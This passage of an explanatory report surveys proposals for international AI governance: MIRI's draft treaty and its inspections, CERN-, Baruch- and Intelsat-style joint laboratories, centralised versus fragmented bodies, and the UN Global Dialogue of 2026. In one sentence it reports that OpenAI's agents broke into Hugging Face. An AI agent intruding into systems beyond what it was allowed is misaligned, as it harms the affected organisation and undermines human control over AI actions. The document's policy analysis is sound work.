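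The treaty would also restrict research, to stop the thresholds from going out of date. Scientists could work on AI for medicine or self-driving cars, but not on better ways to train general-purpose models or on more efficient AI chips. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, since people can come up with new ideas without a datacentre. Scher and colleagues reply that only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including automated code reviews and sting operations. A government could use some of these against scientists it dislikes for other reasons.

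A technical body and an Executive Council would run the treaty. The technical body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, it could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. Either country could veto anything the technical body did. Other states could join the treaty, and perhaps later the Council. Members would not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty.

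A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation within five days and then for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Council agreed, the accused state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on datacentres. Members would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the actions afterwards. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

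The voting rule makes this process much weaker against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory, and presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. MIRI's researchers modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. In a serious dispute between the two powers, enforcement would depend on their intelligence services and the threat of force. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but inspectors would already be in the declared datacentres and might settle many suspicions before they became dangerous.

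Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not want such a treaty yet, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust. They also admit that it would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead in AI and risking leaks of secrets. Whether the treaty is worth these sacrifices depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. It may seem reasonable to someone who puts the risk at 10%, but someone who puts it at one in a million will think it holds back medicine and science for very little benefit.

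### Can the nuclear model carry over to AI?

Critics often object that AI chips have many more uses than enriched uranium. The same chips can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's software or forecast the weather, so restricting them interferes with much more of the economy than restricting uranium does. Supporters reply that the rules can be limited to very large amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's researchers add that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

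That reply works better for training models than for running them. Running an existing model can also be dangerous if it is good enough at hacking or AI research, and inspectors would find it much harder to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They warn that checks will get harder and more expensive as models improve, and may become impossible. The case for their particular treaty therefore weakens the longer governments wait.

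An agency that inspects AI projects itself would have more trouble protecting secrets, which is the main reason Trager and colleagues preferred to audit governments. A nuclear inspector can weigh a container of uranium without learning how to build a better reactor, but an AI inspector may have to examine a company's code and training data. Ideally, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, one side could prove its compliance to the other while both keep their most important secrets. One idea is to use small computers that both sides have checked and that report only whether a training run followed the rules. In the meantime, MIRI's treaty would let reviewers see data on site under supervision and forbid inspectors from taking any of it away, though they could still remember a clever method they saw.

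An inspector can find and seal stray uranium, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published it or a thief has stolen it. MIRI's treaty therefore tries to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Its limits on further training could also slow people who want to improve a published model, and running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips. But neither of these constraints does much about a dangerous model that already exists and runs on a small number of chips.

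OpenAI's founders raised the related worry that control would require mass surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates chips in a few places. They think the alternative is worse, because a handful of people in one company might control superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. Their argument is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin now for a benefit that might never come.

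The most serious objection is that nobody can force a great power to comply. The name "an IAEA for AI" is misleading on this point, because the IAEA was never meant to stop the United States or China from building bombs. Its full safeguards apply only to states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because their companies build most frontier models. Either country could veto any action by the Security Council.

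A better precedent may be an agreement in which the strongest states limit themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals and checked each other's compliance. Neither could punish the other through a court, but if one cheated, the other could leave the treaty and start building again. That threat is enough if both sides prefer the limit to a race and each can detect cheating early enough to catch up. A state had years to respond to cheating on missiles, but an AI developer with 29,000 chips needs only about 100 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with ten times as many chips could in principle finish in 10.

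## Could states develop advanced AI together?

Some proposals would have states build advanced AI in a laboratory they own together, staffed by people from every member state. This would avoid part of the difficulty inspectors face in working out what is happening in datacentres that belong to somebody else. Supporters often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. But people use the name for at least three designs, which would affect an AI race very differently.

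### Three laboratories with one name

The **AI Safety Project**, one of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues proposed, would only do safety research. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, and companies would agree to let its staff study their models. This access is difficult to arrange because a researcher who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it or learn how to build another. Ho and colleagues point out that some research needs less access. Researchers trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour can do it over the internet, as a customer would. Those studying how a model works inside need its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but can often use an older model that the company is less anxious to protect.

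A **shared developer** would build or buy frontier models while companies kept building their own. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative could take this form. Its main job would be to supply countries that companies serve badly, for instance because the models work poorly in their languages. More speculatively, it could give a neutral group of states a powerful system of their own, so that they would have less fear of falling behind a rival. It could also use its models to find security flaws in power grids or hospitals. But models that are good at this are also good at exploiting the flaws, so the Collaborative might spread the danger it was meant to reduce.

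An **exclusive developer** would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set compute threshold. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed such an institution and suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty sets the same limit, which about 290 H100 chips would reach in 100 days. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to make provably safe versions. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded.

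| | AI Safety Project | Shared developer (Frontier AI Collaborative) | Exclusive developer (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Led at first by governments, companies and charities that worry about AI risk; broad later | States and companies, perhaps without states likely to misuse the models | Any state that signs the treaty, ideally with the US and China among the founders |
| Funding | Contributions from members, with no fixed formula | Member states and development programmes | Member states, with no fixed formula |
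| Security | Staff see only the parts of a model they need | Tight control over copies of the models | Offline computers, background checks, prison for leaks |
| Who may use the results | Everyone, for safety findings; members may own or license other inventions | Members and poorly served countries | Members, after checks that a result is safe to release |
| Private developers | Carry on, and lend their models | Carry on, and may sell to the project | Must stop above the threshold; may still build narrow systems, such as medical imaging |

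Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside left open whether their joint laboratory would be exclusive, which would greatly affect its influence on a race. The Safety Project would leave the race as it is but might make the competitors' products safer. A shared developer would add one more competitor. Only MAGIC would stop other developers, and it would have to enforce a ban to do so, which is difficult because hidden chips are hard to find.

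### Why CERN worked

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone, and about two dozen states now pay for it. Each state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade.

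Particle physics made cooperation at CERN unusually easy. Finding a new particle gives no country an advantage in trade or war, so members have little reason to hide results or cheat. No company wants to build a collider that large, so physicists who want to use the best machine have to go to CERN, and CERN doesn't need a competitor's permission to do its research.

Frontier AI has hardly any of these advantages. Its results are worth a great deal to companies and armies, and the companies keep their methods secret. Pooling costs would still help most countries, which can't afford a frontier model. But American and Chinese companies already pay for their own, so the two states whose membership matters most have the least need to share costs. This could change if costs keep rising. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its note *What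 an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continue.

Safety research is the part of AI that most resembles physics at CERN. Many of its findings are useful to everyone and give nobody much of an advantage, and companies may produce too little of it because they can't easily charge for it. Chatham House gives reliability tests and tools for auditing models as examples. A computing centre should also be quicker to build than a collider, since its owners can add chips in batches. But a joint laboratory may miss some risks that only appear when people use a model. It would also depend on companies to tell it about their newest systems, and they might do so late.

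Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of an institution with exclusive control of a technology. CERN does have exclusive control of the Large Hadron Collider, but only because nobody else has paid to build a similar one, which no treaty forbids. The precedent for banning everyone else from developing a technology comes from atomic energy.

### The plan to own the atom

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The State Department asked a group of consultants, led in practice by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control the technology. In March they completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials who oversaw the work. It proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own or lease every useful uranium and thorium deposit in the world and run the plants that could make bomb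 material. Countries could still operate safer research reactors and power stations under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argues that it is hard to tell whether a lawful uranium mine also supplies a secret bomb programme. But if only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The Authority could also design its plants to be easy to audit, and its inspectors would be better because many would be researchers who kept up with the science, including the science of explosives. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would have a commanding lead.

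MAGIC uses much the same logic, which works less well for AI because large datacentres outside MAGIC would still be lawful. Inspectors would again have to find out what their owners used them for, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose relying at first on cloud companies' records.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the main changes. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Private companies could keep mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before the United States gave up anything of similar value. The Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then back out. Henry Wallace, the US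 commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan of his own. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each state would punish its own violators. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram, *501.BC Atomic/6–2646*, and said the basic issue was inspection.

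Neither government showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, the Wilson Center explains, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

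Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than it seemed. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even with much better diplomacy. Whichever steps came first, one side would have gained an early advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a country that already had the bomb. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they believed the Soviet Union was a long way from building a bomb. Stalin was already committed to building one. Oppenheimer's original version of the plan avoided some of Baruch's provocations, but it would not have changed Stalin's mind.

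This is one case, and the circumstances were unusual. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and their interests were more directly opposed. But governments owned atomic technology then, while private companies lead in AI, and no AI disaster has shocked the world as Hiroshima did. A joint AI project would probably run into the same dispute over the order of steps. The United States would lose its lead if American companies had to hand over their models before it could check China's datacentres, while China would be in the position Stalin refused if it had to open its datacentres first.

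The episode offers some encouragement to people who propose institutions like MAGIC. The United States made sharing control of nuclear weapons its official policy within a year of first using them, while it was still the only country that had them. Proposals that look hopeless can become policy quickly after a shock, although Zaidi and Dafoe add that much of the support was shallow or cynical.

### Satellites as a model

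Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on a project that was built, the global communications satellite system owned by the international organisation Intelsat. In the early 1960s, the United States led in communications satellites and could have set up a network alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a private network that mostly served rich countries. In 1964 it signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create Intelsat.

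Members put in money and paid to use the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Votes depended on use, which gave the United States about 60%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to persuade at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

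Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It moved quickly partly because few countries took part in the talks, and partly because the first agreement was temporary. The Europeans accepted American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, until regional networks and then undersea cables took its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

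Intelsat is better evidence than CERN that states can share a technology with commercial and strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they can share something they could use as a weapon, because armed forces built their own satellite systems and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Intelsat also did not end a rivalry between great powers. The United States created it partly to beat the Soviet Union, which set up a smaller network of its own in 1971.

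Forethought's 2026 note bases a draft treaty on this history and describes the draft as tentative and surely wrong in many details. "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. China could join later, and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group might make that easier.

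The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, however, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 67.5% of those votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

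The real limit on American power would be a separate condition that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight. Forethought includes this condition in its description of the project but not in the draft treaty.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the project's datacentres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock it unless two-thirds agreed. This would help, but the project has to unlock a model to run it, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States.

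### Would a joint project be safer?

The main attraction of joint development is that members would no longer have to race each other. If the United States and China both belonged to MAGIC and trusted its ban, neither would need to fear the other's AI laboratories. A project limited to the United States and its allies would do much less to reduce racing. It could end competition among American companies, but China would face a stronger rival and might race harder, a risk that Forethought acknowledges.

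Forethought's case for an alliance relies more on having a large lead. A project far ahead of everyone else could pause for several months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. That would help safety, but the project would first have to outpace its rivals by a wide margin. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which the note's author accepts in exchange for more control.

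A joint project could also bring together safety researchers who now work for competing companies and may not be free to share what they learn. But Ho et al. and Chatham House both worry that an institute devoted to safety would draw researchers away from the companies that build new systems. Joint appointments might solve this if companies let staff share what they had learned with the institute. A laboratory that built its own frontier models would avoid this problem but create others.

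One problem is that an institution with the world's only advanced AI might become very hard for any government to control. Hausenloy and colleagues want to share the benefits fairly among members, but say little about how members would overrule or replace the people in charge. Forethought argues that a group of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single government, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. This is plausible if the alternative is a purely American project, but less convincing if the alternative is several regulated companies, none of which would have a monopoly. Forethought also lists concentration of power among its main doubts.

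Theft is another worry, since a spy would need to get into only one place. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that secrets can be kept, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies were among those people, which weakens the example. A better reply is that a thief today can choose between several companies and needs to succeed at only one, so a single well-guarded site might still be an improvement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few carefully vetted people did the most sensitive research. That would protect the models, but members would lose much of the benefit of having their own people inside.

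Joint projects also tend to be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, is many years behind schedule. Intelsat avoided some of this delay by awarding contracts on price and quality rather than reserving a share of the work for each member. Going slowly is part of MAGIC's purpose, and becomes a weakness only if someone outside the project is going faster or if safer kinds of AI turn out to be impossible. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far that safer kinds are possible.

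*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies continue developing AGI under government rules, and that people and states around the world buy shares in them. This would be much quicker to arrange than a new laboratory. It would also spread the profits more widely, but owning a few shares in a foreign company would not give a government much say over what that company builds.

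The hardest problem may be persuading the countries that lead in AI to join. Countries with no frontier company would gain access and a vote, but the leading countries would give up their lead, and those that think they can catch up would give up the chance. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny advanced chips to states outside MAGIC, but they set aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Forethought's offer is cleverer. Countries that merely refrain from training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and a share of the profits, without having to join. This might well satisfy most of the world, but probably not a government that expects AGI to determine who dominates the next century.

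### What governments are building

Europe has the largest public projects that resemble any of these designs. In February 2026, the European Commission and EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened a competition to train a European frontier model. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) sets a target of more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). EUROPA will publish a model that works in all 24 official EU languages.

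This project is the closest to the idea of a shared developer. Several states provide the computers, and a private consortium builds a model that serves languages other developers may neglect. But the project's purpose is to help Europe compete, and it does not require other developers to slow down. The consortium will also give the model away, so nobody will be able to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The scale is modest for a frontier project, as EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for one year.

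The Commission is also planning RAISE, a "virtual institute" that EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes as a "CERN for AI". RAISE would help scientists use AI in their own fields, so it has little in common with the safety laboratory that many people mean by that phrase. In Germany, the public innovation agency SPRIND is paying ten competing European teams to look for approaches to AI that the leading companies have missed. The agency hopes the teams will catch up with those companies by taking a different route.

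The closest thing to a joint project in AI safety research is still the network of AI safety institutes, which has no shared laboratory, budget or staff.

No government has begun anything like MAGIC, and Europe's project would break MAGIC's rules. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model that used all of its 400 billion parameters for every token would therefore pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 420 billion tokens, and developers now routinely train on more than ten trillion.

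## Should there be one world body, a club of states or many bodies?

A scientific panel, a standards body, an inspectorate and a joint laboratory could all belong to one organisation, or each could stand alone with its own members. The debate is mostly between three designs. A central body would be open to every state and govern most of AI. A club would start with the few states that host frontier developers and let others in later. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none in charge of the others. AI is governed roughly this way now.

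### One organisation for everything

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other treaties. Trade has a fairly centralised system under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body can have more authority. The WTO has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The environmental agreements, by contrast, have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct the mistake. AI bodies could easily conflict in a similar way if one promoted openly published models to help poor countries while another tried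 to stop dangerous models from spreading.

One organisation should also be cheaper. Separate bodies each need a secretariat and compete for the same few experts, and small countries have to fund another delegation for every extra meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes five weeks of summer 2026 in which governments discussed AI at a G7 summit in France, an American-led meeting in Washington, three overlapping UN events in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai. A small foreign ministry, unlike a large one, has to choose which of these to follow.

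But central bodies take a long time to set up. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and it took another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also dealt with harder subjects such as farming and patents. A few states hold most AI technology, and companies know much more about it than governments do. Cihon and colleagues add that either condition slows talks on a new technology.

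They also worry that a single body would be easier to capture, since lobbyists would need to win over only one institution. But rich companies and states also have an advantage when there are many forums to attend. The argument that a central body would be brittle seems stronger. If it fails, everything it governs suffers at once, and if it survives but is weak, it may block better ideas for years. Its founders could reduce this risk by writing rules that expire unless members renew them, or by starting with a narrow remit and adding to it.

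In 2020, Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation, and that governments should watch whether the existing bodies filled the gaps by themselves. That was sensible advice at the time, but six years later some large gaps remain. Apart from the EU's AI Office, no international body could have demanded OpenAI's records after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

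### Many bodies without a head

The fullest case for a regime complex is *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. One of its examples is climate change, where nobody is in charge of all the groups involved. The IPCC assesses the science, a UN convention hosts the negotiations, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects in poorer countries, and coalitions of cities and banks make their own commitments.

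The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons to expect and want a similar set of separate bodies for AI. First, the work is too varied for one institution, since explaining the science to ministers has little in common with limiting military uses. Second, different problems need different members. A body that spreads access to AI should probably include everyone, while one that handles secret test results might work only among a few governments, and another might include companies. Third, separate bodies can start with informal agreements without waiting for a treaty.

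The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reached a similar view. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its 39 experts recommended a network of modest institutions, coordinated by a small office in the UN Secretariat. The General Assembly has since created two of the things they asked for, the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. The experts decided against proposing a powerful agency because it would be difficult to build, but they said this judgement could change if the risks became more acute. By that reasoning, the events of 2026 are a good reason to reconsider such an agency.

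A regime complex has two main weaknesses, which the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. Several bodies may do the same job while other jobs go undone, and no one has to answer for the result. States can also go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries did this with patent and copyright rules in trade. They resisted attempts to settle the matter in a UN body focused on development, and pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

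Much of the argument for a regime complex is a prediction that AI will have many institutions whatever anyone prefers. The Carnegie Endowment is probably right about this, but it doesn't mean those institutions will be enough. Some overlap does little harm in scientific advice or training officials, but it matters much more for safety standards, because a developer facing two incompatible tests will favour the easier one.

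### Starting with the states that build frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier developer, so rules for frontier developers could start with very few signatories. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Those two governments could cover about nine-tenths of that capacity. They would have fewer disagreements to settle than 193 governments, and their officials would have the expertise to understand the tests. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach, with a two-member council.

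The clubs that governments have formed look different. Pax Silica, a US-led group with 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI among friendly countries. Chatham House calls such groups "coalitions of capabilities" because members trade economic benefits and need not share values. A group like this might one day add safety rules and deny chips to states that broke them. But without China, it would leave out the country with the second-largest share of computing power.

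The objection to any club is that it lacks legitimacy, because a few governments would write rules for a technology that affects everyone, and those governments also profit most from it. A club's defenders can answer that a limited agreement protects outsiders too, and that waiting until everyone has a vote would protect nobody. This is a good answer for the first few years, but it gets weaker as the compute needed for a given capability falls. More countries will then be able to host a dangerous project, and the club will need the cooperation of states it left out.

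### The 118 countries outside

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
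| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Only the G7 countries had joined all seven initiatives in the sample, but no other country could have, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers. The sample also leaves out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO members adopted in 2021. So the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven had taken part in some agreements on AI, but they were absent from the smaller groups, where most of the early discussion of frontier safety took place.

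These countries don't all want the same things, but several requests recur, the first being access to AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, reviewed governments' statements to the UN's July 2026 dialogue and found that universal access was the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. On the closely related issue of computing power, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though it acknowledged that this was a rough measure because most of those clusters lack the right chips for advanced AI.

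Testing models in local languages also matters, because their safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups asked for local evaluations and for benchmarks that companies do not control. They said the datasets people now treat as the gold standard largely exclude the global South.

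Finally, these countries want a vote so that they can change the rules, rather than only be consulted on a finished text. States have refused important rules for similar reasons before. India never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because it made an exception for five nuclear powers, and later built its own bombs.

A government might refuse AI standards on similar grounds if the standards preserved the lead of the countries that wrote them. It might also lack the money to hire qualified inspectors, a common problem even in aviation. Or it may care more about getting AI than about restricting it, as Chatham House says many developing countries do. Governments that refuse may lose little. Participants at a closed discussion told Tanner and colleagues that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

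### Paying states to join

Treaties usually attract reluctant countries by offering them something, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative could do the same by giving access to advanced models only to countries that accept safety rules.

Ho and colleagues compared their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative to Gavi, which pools money from governments and foundations, buys vaccines in bulk for lower-income countries and asks each country to pay a larger share as it gets richer. Bulk buying should work for AI too, since a buyer acting for 50 countries could get a better price for computing time than any of them alone. The buyer could also pay a developer to support a language that would otherwise be unprofitable to support.

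The comparison with vaccines has limits. A clinic can use a vaccine with a refrigerator and a nurse, but a ministry needs reliable electricity, good records and trained staff before a model is much use to it. Ho and colleagues accepted that the obstacles go well beyond access. A model that finds security flaws can also be turned against the people who supplied it more easily than a vaccine can.

The supplier could keep control by running the model on its own servers and selling access over the internet. It could then help enforce the rules by cutting off a country that broke them, but it could also cut off a country for other reasons. After the US government's directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A benefit that one foreign government can withdraw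 overnight is a weak incentive to sign a treaty. Access would be a stronger incentive if the treaty specified who could suspend it and gave the affected country a right to appeal.

The UN has proposed a more modest form of benefit-sharing, a global fund that would build basic AI capacity in developing countries by paying for skills, data and computing power. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to UN News (2026). His earlier report to the General Assembly gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from voluntary contributions by governments and charities. That report sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. The fund would help some countries in the lowest tier move up one tier in two to four years, according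 to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

If the fund split $3 billion equally among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, each would get about $25 million. At 2025 prices this would buy roughly 800 H100 chips, far fewer than the 29,000 in the earlier example of a large training run, and leave nothing for electricity or staff. So the fund could help a country adapt existing models to its languages or train AI regulators, but it could not make any country a frontier developer. The Advisory Body acknowledged this limit when it proposed the fund, calling it a way to "put a floor under the AI divide".

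The fund is also a weak incentive to accept safety standards, because the Advisory Body recommended it without making payments depend on them. A country could take the money and ignore the rules. There are good reasons to leave out conditions, since poor countries might see them as blackmail, and a regulator with trained staff is useful even without a treaty. But without conditions, the fund is more a form of aid than a payment in exchange for accepting standards. It was also slow to arrive. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said the fund would not be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures.

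### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Baerbock was speaking at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is the closest thing to a universal forum on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and also to support development and narrow digital divides. The Advisory Body had suggested two meetings a year, at which states could also share information about serious AI incidents. The Assembly settled on one meeting a year of up to two days.

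Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from just over 3,000 people to more than 4,200. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

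Before the meeting, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments probably chose capacity-building because most UN members are developing countries. Their choice suggests that a body in which every government has an equal say would put access and training well ahead of frontier testing in its early years.

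The result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging on four points. The first was that AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, and the second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who can benefit. The third was that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage, and the fourth was that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four is about testing or limiting frontier models.

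Even the agreement on human rights looks limited. According to a post on EJIL: Talk!, human rights went unmentioned in the statements from Japan and from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law.

The campaign groups in the Global Network Initiative's report welcomed the Dialogue but said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice in it, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. They asked the UN to help people from the global South get visas. Visa problems can keep people away even when they have a formal right to attend. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which some experts thought the meeting gave governments in the global South their first real opportunity to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The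 Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### More members or stricter rules

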